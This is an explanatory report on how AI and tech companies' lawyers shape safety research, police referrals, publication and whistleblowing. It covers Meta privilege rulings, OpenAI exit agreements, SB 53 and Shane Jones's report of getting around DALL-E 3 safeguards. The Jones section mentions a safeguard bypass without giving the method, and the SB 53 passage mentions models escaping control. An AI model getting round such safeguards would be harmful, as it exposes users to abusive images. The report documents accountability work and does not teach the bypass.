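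Other changes are meant to stop a conversation before it needs a referral. On October 30, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence, it has notified parents with linked accounts, who may know whether there is a gun in the house. These measures give staff options between doing nothing and calling the police, which should make the dispute less sharp.

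### Are the referral counts comparable?

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made over 200 law-enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026. The investigators seem to have got what they wanted, since at that rate OpenAI would make more than 800 referrals a year, roughly 27 times the top of the old range of 15 to 30.

The increase is probably real, since only a very large difference in definitions could explain all of it. Its size is much less certain, because the old range came from the Journal's reporting and the new figure from the company, and the two may not count the same thing. OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) also notes the lack of a baseline. One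 dangerous person with three accounts could count as one referral or three. ChatGPT may also have had more users, or better detection, so the number could have risen without any change in the threshold for referral.

OpenAI publishes other figures that are easy to confuse with referrals.

| Count | Period | Who starts the process |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 referrals a year | Before the new criteria | OpenAI |
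| 10 emergency requests, with data disclosed in 1 | July–December 2025 | Police or another government agency |
| 28 emergency requests | January–June 2026 | Police or another government agency |
| 126,597 child-safety reports | January–June 2026 | OpenAI, because the law requires it |
| Over 200 referrals | July–September 2026 | OpenAI |

In an emergency request, an agency already suspects someone and asks OpenAI for data. OpenAI received ten of these requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one. In the other nine, the agency may have asked about an account that didn't exist or failed to explain the emergency, so the figures don't show that OpenAI refused to help with nine threats. The law requires the child-safety reports, so their number shows very little about how OpenAI uses its own judgment.

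Even a comparable count wouldn't show whether the new threshold is better. At the invented hit rate of 3.5%, 200 referrals would include seven dangerous people and 193 harmless ones. At 17%, they would include 34 dangerous people, but the company might be missing another 34. OpenAI's announcement linked to two news items as examples of referrals that made a difference, but two successes could occur at either hit rate.

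OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and has promised relevant data and anonymised examples. To test the lawyers' fear of over-reporting, readers would need to know how many referrals the police judged unfounded and what happened to those users. To test the investigators' fear, they would need to know how many users committed serious violence after OpenAI reviewed their conversations and decided not to report them.

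## Do company lawyers weaken safety research?

A study of the violent users a company failed to report might prevent later attacks, but a plaintiff could also use it against the company. Lawyers therefore have a reason to care how researchers word their findings and who reads them. The best-documented evidence of how lawyers respond comes from Meta and concerns research on teenage users of Instagram and Facebook, not on AI models. Since October 2025, four judges have ruled on some or all of the same four internal documents. They disagreed about whether the lawyers' advice was improper and whether all of it was legal advice.

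### The District of Columbia ruling

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. During discovery Meta handed over four documents in which researchers discussed advice from company lawyers, then demanded them back as privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams read them in private and ruled against Meta on October 23, 2025, in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. She described them as follows:

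- In Documents 1 and 2, researchers passed on advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them.
- In Document 3, researchers discussed the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits against Meta.
- In Document 4, researchers recounted legal advice on a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers saw.

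The District made three arguments, and Williams rejected two of them. The first was that Meta's privilege log, the list a party must give of what it is withholding, described the documents too vaguely. Williams had read the documents herself, so she assumed they were privileged and went on to the other arguments. The District also argued that Meta had given up the privilege, because its head of global affairs had denied in a 2021 interview that the company buried research it disliked, and because its researchers had answered questions under oath about lawyers. Williams disagreed because none of them had revealed any specific legal advice. A company can therefore make a sweeping public denial and still withhold legal advice that might contradict it.

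That left the crime-fraud exception. In the District, the party that wants the documents must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and misused the advice. Probable cause requires only a reasonable belief. The exception there also covers other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", a much broader category than crime or fraud.

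Williams then relied mainly on the timing and purpose of the lawyers' advice. A large federal case about teenagers and social media had been under way since October 2022, and the four documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023. Meta was therefore already facing the case when its lawyers advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work, and the lawyers gave that advice to reduce the company's liability. Meta did not dispute that the messages were accurate. Williams concluded that there was probable cause to believe Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, and ordered the company to produce the documents.

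In a footnote she stressed that she had not decided whether Meta committed a crime, fraud or misconduct. Much of her evidence was also second-hand. Researchers were telling each other what lawyers had said, and they could have made cautious advice sound worse than it was.

Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Meta asked Williams to reconsider, but she refused in January 2026 and said the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the messages, according to Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026).

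Meta then petitioned the District's Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an order that corrects a lower court before a case is over. The court denied the petition on July 16, 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the judges would have stepped in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. Williams's order therefore stands, but because the test is so demanding, the denial doesn't necessarily mean the judges agreed with the order.

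### The same documents in California

In January 2026 the federal court in California that oversees the national case refused to apply the exception to the same documents. It let Meta keep the messages confidential on condition that the company produce complete versions of the research documents discussed in them (Xu Yuan, 2026, *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case*). Berman's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* gives the reasoning, quoting at length from a ruling dated June 5. That ruling shares wording with the January order, so the two may be one decision published twice.

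The plaintiffs in California accused Meta's lawyers of advising spoliation, which means destroying evidence or altering it so nobody can recover the original. The outcome therefore depended on whether the earlier drafts still existed.

Documents 1 and 2 concerned the proposal for a study called MYST. Researchers had discussed changing its language, but one wrote that they "ultimately" had not, and Meta had produced seven versions of the study. Document 3 dealt with redesigning the same study, and the disputed messages did not mention altering evidence. In Document 4, the team had changed its slides after lawyers suggested edits, but Meta had kept the earlier slides. The court ordered Meta to hand over the drafts from before and after the advice, and said the plaintiffs could try again if those drafts did not exist.

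The states kept trying. In a May 18 order, unsealed in June, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang told Meta to produce the original slide deck but again refused to give the states access to the messages about it, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

A state court in Los Angeles reached a similar result three days after the January ruling. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs may still criticize the research and Meta's failure to publish it, but they may not see the legal advice behind those choices.

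These rulings protect plaintiffs better than they protect teenagers. A plaintiff who has both drafts can see that someone removed a warning, but an executive who had to decide in 2023 what to build saw only the edited slides. Comparing drafts also works poorly when lawyers redesign a study before anyone collects data, because the draft shows the original questions but nobody gathered the answers.

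### The slides for Instagram's chief

In August 2026, the trial of a lawsuit by twenty-nine states against Meta revealed what the lawyers had edited. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had also presided over *Musk v. Altman*, heard the case in Oakland. MLex (2026) describes a July 7, 2023 chat among members of Instagram's teen well-being team that matches Document 4 in date and subject.

The team was preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. One company lawyer began editing the deck, and at least five others joined in. They removed figures showing that teenagers saw bullying, self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate. They also changed "worried" to "care deeply" in a line about how teenagers and parents felt about social media.

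Meagan Palatino, a member of the team, guessed that the lawyers did not want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. She later copied into the chat an in-house lawyer's instruction to get the deck "buttoned up" so that it created no litigation risk for Mosseri or Eulenstein. The instruction is good evidence of what the lawyer wanted, whereas her earlier guess shows only how a colleague interpreted the edits.

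The lawyers did not erase the findings from the company's records. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that he was surprised because he had never been told to hide data from leadership before. He was eventually allowed to give the figures aloud, and the slides linked to reports that contained them, according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. Under questioning by Meta's lawyer, he said the 1.5 figure had appeared on a different slide, The Jerusalem Post reported. He also said the presentation led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024. Fogu still works at Meta, which may have influenced his testimony, but Teen Accounts did launch, so the edits evidently didn't stop the team from getting its proposal through.

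They could still have weakened the proposal or delayed its approval. A figure that a presenter mentions once is easier to forget than one on the opening slide, and busy executives don't open every link. The cybersecurity investigators whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts about replacing written reports with oral briefings.

Mosseri testified that he hadn't known about the lawyers' instruction and had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. He defended legal review as a way to ensure documents were accurate. But when a lawyer for Colorado asked who would better understand which data to show him, he agreed that a lawyer would be "a less qualified designer than a product designer", according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

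George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Instagram, had worried that few teenagers used the safety team's tools. He testified that his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed "partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits" (MLex, 2026). The Associated Press account, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026), has "primarily" instead of "partially". The difference matters because almost any safety team exists partly to reduce legal risk. In either version, the jury heard one manager's opinion second-hand.

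On August 26 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with the 29 states, and Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day. As a result, neither she nor the jury decided whether removing the figures had helped deceive anyone.

### Where legal advice ends and business advice begins

Gonzalez Rogers took a different approach from Williams to the 2023 chat, asking whether the lawyers were giving legal advice at all. If they weren't, the messages were never privileged and no exception to privilege was needed.

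She had set out her approach on August 21, when Meta tried to stop Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, from testifying that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. She refused to ban the testimony outright and said she would rule on each communication separately. According to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), she would not enforce privilege over changes requested by "a lawyer with a business hat on". In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice.

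Meta won part of the argument. Gonzalez Rogers found that one exhibit consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion, and she protected it. She also doubted that Sattizahn's testimony was relevant, because he had studied virtual reality and the case was about social media.

She then gave an example of what privilege covers. A researcher writes a report, a lawyer tells the researcher in a privileged message to change it, and the company publishes a revised version. The message can stay secret, but the researcher can still testify about what was in the original, unless that content was itself legal in nature. If the original gave a rate of 2.5 and the revised version left it out, a jury could learn both facts without reading the lawyer's reasons.

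Four days later, she applied this approach to the July 2023 chat and overruled the magistrate judge's earlier decisions, over Meta's strong objection. She held that the text Meta had blacked out was business advice. The states received the full text mid-trial and showed it to the jury that day.

| Judge or court | Was the chat privileged? | Did the crime-fraud exception apply? | What the other side got |
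|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, District of Columbia | Assumed so | Yes | The messages |
| Magistrate judge, federal court in California | Yes | No | The slides before and after the edits |
| State court, Los Angeles | Yes | No | The research, but not the advice |
| Gonzalez Rogers, federal court in California | Not the redacted parts | She did not need it | The messages |

The disagreement comes partly from different tests for attorney-client privilege. Federal courts in California look at the primary purpose of each communication, while state courts there look mainly at the purpose of the lawyer-client relationship. A lawyer's comment on a slide is therefore easier to protect in state court, which helps explain why the Los Angeles judge had restricted Sattizahn's testimony in a similar case.

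Courts also differ on the standard of proof for the exception. Federal courts in the western states generally require the party seeking the documents to show that the exception more likely than not applies. If a judge thought there was a 40% chance that a company had used legal advice to further a fraud, that could be enough for probable cause in the District of Columbia but would fall short in California.

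The judges also had different evidence. The federal court considered sworn statements from Meta employees who denied altering or deleting research, while Williams refused to consider the additional evidence Meta offered. The misconduct at issue in California was spoliation (destroying or altering evidence), while in the District it was obscuring liability, which lawyers can do without destroying anything.

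Gonzalez Rogers's approach gives researchers the most protection, because it doesn't require proof of serious wrongdoing by a lawyer. It is also less predictable. David Levine, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that separating legal from business advice tends to be a "judgment call". An instruction to "take out the 2.5 figure" could be legal advice if the lawyer thinks the figure is inaccurate and would mislead a regulator, and business advice if the lawyer thinks it will displease the boss.

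Meta had probably been claiming legal privilege over too many documents. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the company had taken more than 73,841 documents off its privilege logs and released them, months after the deadline for gathering evidence. A judge later ordered Meta to review its claims on 300 more. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the plaintiffs complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. Overclaiming privilege keeps research from opponents in court, but it doesn't show that anyone changed the research.

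The exception has also come up in an AI case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where writers accuse Meta of infringing their copyright. In February 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria agreed to read some of Meta's privileged documents in private, and noted in the *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge* that the bar for such a reading is relatively low. That September, a magistrate judge refused in the court's *Discovery Order* to apply the exception to a disputed document. People who sue AI companies may therefore find it much easier to get a judge to read the lawyers' advice than to get access to it themselves.

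### The case for the lawyers

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, backed Meta's petition in the District of Columbia. Their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that Williams treated ordinary legal work as misconduct. Almost any advice on reducing legal risk makes a company's liability harder to prove, so if "obfuscating" liability is enough to lose the privilege, the privilege protects very little of that advice.

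The brief gives examples of company lawyers' usual advice, such as telling an employee not to present a guess as the company's conclusion or not to write "this is negligence" in meeting notes. It also cites an article for in-house counsel on how to avoid creating the "internal document from hell". Such advice can improve research. If a scientist finds a correlation and writes that one thing caused the other, a lawyer who objects is right about the science as well as the law.

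The Chamber and NetChoice also dispute a second reason Williams gave in January, that the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud. They say a company could lose its privilege under that reasoning whenever someone accuses it of fraud. They predict that companies would stop asking lawyers for advice and censor their own documents instead.

The argument is persuasive that Williams's wording is so broad that it could cover a lawyer who only corrects exaggerations. It is less persuasive about the slides. The researcher isn't qualified to give a legal opinion such as "This is negligence", but is the person best qualified to report a measurement such as the rate at which teenagers see eating-disorder content. If a lawyer thinks a measurement is misleading, the researcher can add a caveat and leave the number in.

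The prediction about self-censorship is harder to assess because companies already censor themselves for reasons other than legal advice. They can keep findings from employees without lawyers editing the research. Mosseri testified that after the 2021 leak of internal research known as the Facebook Files, Instagram moved sensitive work on teenagers into a single team and cut other employees' access to it.

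### Legal review of AI papers at Google

The closest parallel in AI research is Google's review of papers on "sensitive topics", which Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters revealed in December 2020. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they pursued subjects such as face analysis or the categorization of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers writing about content recommendation systems to strike a positive tone, but not to hide from the real challenges. They removed every reference to Google's products from the paper.

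Lawyers were most clearly involved in a paper showing that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. According to Reuters, the paper's authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails, and the authors removed a discussion of how such leaks might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. One author, Nicholas Carlini, later complained to colleagues that Google's lawyers had required softer words, such as "risks" instead of "dangers" and "considerations" instead of "concerns". Google denied that the lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately.

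Both accounts may be partly right. A computer scientist can easily misuse a legal term like "breach", but "dangers" isn't one. The published paper still explained how to extract the data and warned that larger models were more vulnerable, so engineers elsewhere could act on it. But it no longer included the authors' view of what the leaks might mean in law, a question that later became central to copyright suits against AI companies.

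The best-known dispute of that period provides less evidence about lawyers' influence. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, left in December 2020 after managers told her to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru said Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on reducing those risks and that the company was improving its review process.

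### Publication limits at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

More recent limits on publishing seem to come more from competition than from legal risk. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. The company delayed generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the design behind modern language models today, as Google did in 2017.

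Some of the reported cases concerned safety. In one, Google DeepMind allegedly stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. Google DeepMind said its updated policies preserved researchers' ability to publish. Removing lawyers from the process would probably change little here, since product managers have their own reasons to keep a discovery from competitors.

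In December 2025, Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that, according to four people, OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic harms, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the company that September. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

Jason Kwon, the former general counsel who now supervises OpenAI's lawyers and investigators, answered in an internal memo that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. But he wrote that as a company putting AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's economists do rigorous work, including on where disruption may arise.

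Kwon has a legal background, but his objection was about strategy, and nothing in the reported dispute suggests that a lawyer edited a study. If staff are right that OpenAI avoided unwelcome topics, it more likely did so to influence public debate, as Cunningham described. This kind of pressure is harder to detect than edits to a slide, because if nobody starts a study, there is no earlier draft to check.

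### Safety tests under privilege

A lab could try to keep damaging results out of court by having its lawyers commission the tests. Suppose researchers simulate 500 conversations between teenagers and a new chatbot, and find that the chatbot encourages disordered eating in 40. Even if a lawyer ordered the test, legal privilege would cover only part of what follows.

| Item | Privileged? | Why |
|---|---|---|
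| The 500 conversations and the count of 40 | No | They are facts about the chatbot |
| A researcher's confidential question to counsel about whether the law requires a warning to users | Very likely | The researcher is asking for legal advice |
| Information that staff gather at counsel's request once a lawsuit is likely | Probably | Counsel needs it to advise the company |
| Counsel's suggestion to leave the 40 off a slide for executives | Disputed | Gonzalez Rogers would probably call it business advice |
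| The slides before and after the change | No | Opponents can compare them even if the advice stays secret |

The law firm McGuireWoods describes an April 2026 ruling that supports the third row. A magistrate judge protected emails between two Illinois county employees even though no lawyer took part in the exchange. The emails contained information that the county's attorney had requested after a worker's dismissal. A lab investigating an incident could rely on similar reasoning, but it would have more trouble applying it to a test it runs before every launch, for the same reason that Premera could not withhold its routine technology audits.

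The argument for privileged testing is that people are franker when they don't expect a jury to read what they write. A researcher might tell a lawyer, "I think we caused this when we trained the model to be more agreeable." The researcher may be wrong, and the statement would sound like a confession in court, but both the lawyer and whoever has to fix the model need to hear it. A company worried about lawsuits might also agree to a privileged test when it would otherwise run none.

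The argument against it is that confidentiality limits who can learn from the result. To protect the privilege, counsel will want few people to read the report, and those few may not include the engineers who train the next model or the committee that decides on the release. If the committee receives a summary without the figure of 40, it may approve a chatbot that it would have sent back. A court may later decide that the test was ordinary business, and the company would then have to give the plaintiffs a report it had withheld from its own engineers.

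Encouraging candour is a good reason to keep a researcher's conversation with a lawyer confidential, but not to restrict the test results. A lab can send the test conversations and the count to safety staff in an ordinary report, while counsel writes a separate memo on what the company might owe. Researchers can speculate about fault confidentially with the lawyer, as long as any technical explanation that might help fix the model also goes into the ordinary report.

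The drawback is that plaintiffs could obtain the ordinary report, so a company that worries mainly about liability has a reason not to run the test. For companies that do test, a simple rule would prevent much of what happened to the Instagram slides. Lawyers could question a number and ask for a caveat, but only the researchers could remove the number, and they would have to tell the executives that they had.

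## What may staff and outside assessors make public?

A researcher whose number is removed from a slide may want to tell someone outside the company. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some AI staff who do so, but it covers few employees and only the gravest dangers, and it does not protect those who tell the public. Outside assessors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI and have a right to publish their findings, although both companies can remove information first.

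### Shane Jones's deleted letter

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested image generators on his own initiative. In late 2023 he found a way around some safeguards in DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft used in its image tool, Copilot Designer. He told his managers on December 1, and they asked him to also file a report in the company's security system. The same day, the security team replied that it monitored threats to Microsoft's network and accounts, referred him to OpenAI's website and closed the case. Jones wrote to OpenAI on December 9 and got no reply, GeekWire reported.

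On December 14 Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He also told his managers about the letter because Microsoft had an observer on that board. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to Microsoft's own board, Jones (2024) recounts that his manager then told him the legal department demanded he delete the post immediately and would email its reasons. He deleted it, but says the reasons never came and the lawyers refused to communicate with him directly.

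Like Murati, Jones learned what the lawyers thought from a manager, but he wasn't senior enough to get them on the phone. The evidence of what they asked for is therefore second-hand, and there is no evidence of why they asked for it. Jones wondered whether they wanted to avoid bad press. They may also have worried about Microsoft's obligations to OpenAI, or about an employee announcing an unrepaired flaw in a partner's product. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish, and Jones had given OpenAI five days. But his post didn't explain how to exploit the flaw, and a lawyer worried about disclosure could have briefly explained that concern to him.

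### Microsoft's answer

Jones wrote to three members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general on January 30, 2024. Microsoft responded that it had investigated his report and that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. The company also said that it had recommended he use its internal channels before going public, and that a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI. OpenAI also said the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Neither company explained the demand to delete the letter in its statement.

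The point about internal channels is weak, because Jones could show the message in which Microsoft's security team closed his case. The technical dispute is harder to judge. A technique can get past one safeguard and be stopped by another, so Jones could have been right about the model and Microsoft right about its products.

His later complaints didn't depend on the flaw. By March he was complaining that Copilot Designer included sexualised images of women in its responses to harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a car accident. OpenAI had disclosed a similar tendency in DALL-E 3's system card, so the risk was already public. Jones objected to Microsoft advertising the tool for "Anyone. Anywhere. Any Device." and rating its Android app as suitable for everyone. He wanted the company to withdraw the tool or, failing that, add warnings and raise the age rating to 17. The legal department's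 silence is more surprising here because whether an advert misleads parents is a question for lawyers as much as engineers.

Jones also described the reporting system as confusing and immature. Reports sent to the Office of Responsible AI's address for concerns went to five employees and got no tracking number. A senior leader on Copilot Designer told him that the office didn't forward reports about the product to the team working on it. His concerns were still widely seen, because his post on an internal forum for senior leaders got more than 70,000 views.

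On March 6, 2024, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and to the Microsoft board committee that hears about responsible AI. He asked the committee to investigate whether the legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete the earlier letter. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but said nothing more, according to *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024). Microsoft thanked him for his testing and again pointed to its internal channels.

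AIWI's *Shane Jones*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, found no public sign that the FTC or the board had acted on his requests. Copilot Designer stayed on the market, but after CNBC journalists reproduced the images, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. OpenAI met him to discuss his concerns, and he kept his job. Jones may have had more effect through the press than through three months of internal reports, though Microsoft may already have been working on the filters.

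### Contracts that limit what people say

Microsoft didn't need a special contract to get the letter taken down. Most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a manager's instruction is usually enough. Companies have other ways to restrict what people say when they have left or are about to leave.

A confidentiality agreement forbids staff to reveal the company's non-public information, typically even after they leave. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticize the company, even if the criticism is true or based on public facts. Staff have more reason to keep both promises if the company can cancel their equity. Many AI staff receive much of their pay as shares or similar units. These vest (become theirs) over several years, but staff may still need the company's permission to sell them.

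Suppose an engineer leaves a lab with vested units worth $2 million and believes the lab launched a model before finishing the tests. Her confidentiality agreement bars her from publishing the test results, but she could still say she thinks the lab is careless. A non-disparagement clause would bar her from saying that too. To enforce either promise, the lab would normally have to sue, which would draw attention to her criticism and open its files to discovery. If the lab can cancel her units instead, she would have to sue to get them back.

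Federal law already limits confidentiality agreements. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect an engineer who reveals one to report a launch that was early but legal.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used all of these tools together. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising it for life and from admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, declined to sign and expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

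Altman responded publicly the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the team not catching it sooner.

Piper then obtained the documents. Altman had signed the April 2023 papers for the company that held employees' units, and those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel the units or block their sale. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" vested units. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, had signed the agreement containing the non-disparagement clause. When some employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI pressed them to sign within days.

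The signatures don't prove that anyone read the clauses or show who drafted them. Altman's account is possible, because a chief executive signs many long documents that lawyers have prepared. The same excuse is less plausible for Kwon, because the letter was short and plain and he had been the company's general counsel. A lawyer told only to protect the company would propose clauses like these, but someone in management had to decide whether a lab with a public safety mission should use them.

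Later that month OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Those released could now criticise the company, but they still had to keep confidential information secret, including test results.

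In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. According to the Washington Post, they alleged that staff had to give up whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to regulators. A federal rule forbids companies from impeding reports to the commission about possible securities violations. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

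The same month, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's former employees, like some of OpenAI's, had signed non-disparagement agreements. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anthropic now publishes an anti-retaliation policy for staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Whom the law protects

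California's SB 53, which also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, bars frontier developers from making rules or contracts that stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers. Developers also may not punish those employees for reporting them. The protection depends on three conditions.

The employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This covers a researcher who tests whether models can help with weapons, but probably not a product engineer who happens to find the same problem. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law's frontier AI rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk". Roughly, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more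 than $1 billion of damage, and if it involves help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Finally, the report must go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem.

An OpenAI investigator who wanted to tell the state attorney general how the Tumbler Ridge account was handled would have met the last condition but not the second. The number of people killed and injured was below the threshold, and the definition leaves out this kind of risk.

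Once a qualifying employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who files a report an update at least once a month, and inform officers and directors every quarter. A requirement like this would have addressed Jones's complaint about tracking numbers.

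Other employees in California can rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It covers reports to the authorities or a manager about suspected lawbreaking, but not about dangerous conduct that is legal.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers many more people, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff who learned of a breach through work. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act. People can report through the company's internal channel or to an authority, and the AI Office, which supervises large models for the European Commission, has had its own anonymous channel since November 2025. The directive also protects some public statements, generally only after the person has reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. Someone can go public sooner if the public is in imminent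 or manifest danger, or if a report to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or be ignored. The directive does not lift legal professional privilege, so it wouldn't protect an engineer who published counsel's advice.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors generally, not only the specialists covered by SB 53. They could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. They could report to regulators, Congress or managers, and an employment contract could not waive the protection.

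### Jones's conduct under these rules

Jones took his concerns to his managers, OpenAI, the public, Congress, a state attorney general, the FTC and Microsoft's board. None of the AI-specific rules existed then, and his employer was based in Washington state, but his case is a good test of what those rules would cover.

| Rule | Was he the right kind of employee? | Was it the right kind of danger? | Would it protect the LinkedIn letter? | Would it protect his other reports? |
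|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, since he tested DALL-E 3 on his own initiative | No, harmful images are far below the threshold | No | No, although the FTC and his managers are permitted recipients |
| EU directive | Yes, if he had worked in the EU | Only if the images or the marketing breached a listed EU law | Probably not | Those to Microsoft and to a competent authority, if there was a breach |
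| Federal bill | Yes | Arguably, as a danger to public safety or health | No | Probably those to managers, Congress and the FTC |

The main difficulty with the letter under European rules is timing. Jones published it 13 days after his first report, and he had not gone to a public authority. He would have had to argue that the danger was imminent or manifest. That argument could have succeeded for a tool that produced disturbing images for children, but this is far from certain.

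The federal bill fits Jones's case best because it protects reports of danger without setting a minimum number of deaths. But even that bill would have let Microsoft's lawyers demand that he delete the post. It may be reasonable not to protect public statements, since an engineer may be wrong about a flaw, or may be right and help attackers find it, while a regulator can check the claim first. That argument is weaker if the regulator then takes no visible action, as happened with Jones's letter to the FTC.

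### Assessors with a desk in the building

Outside assessors avoid part of this problem because they negotiate the right to publish before they start. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, offices, company hardware and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants trusted outsiders to see the evidence and publish their reasoning.

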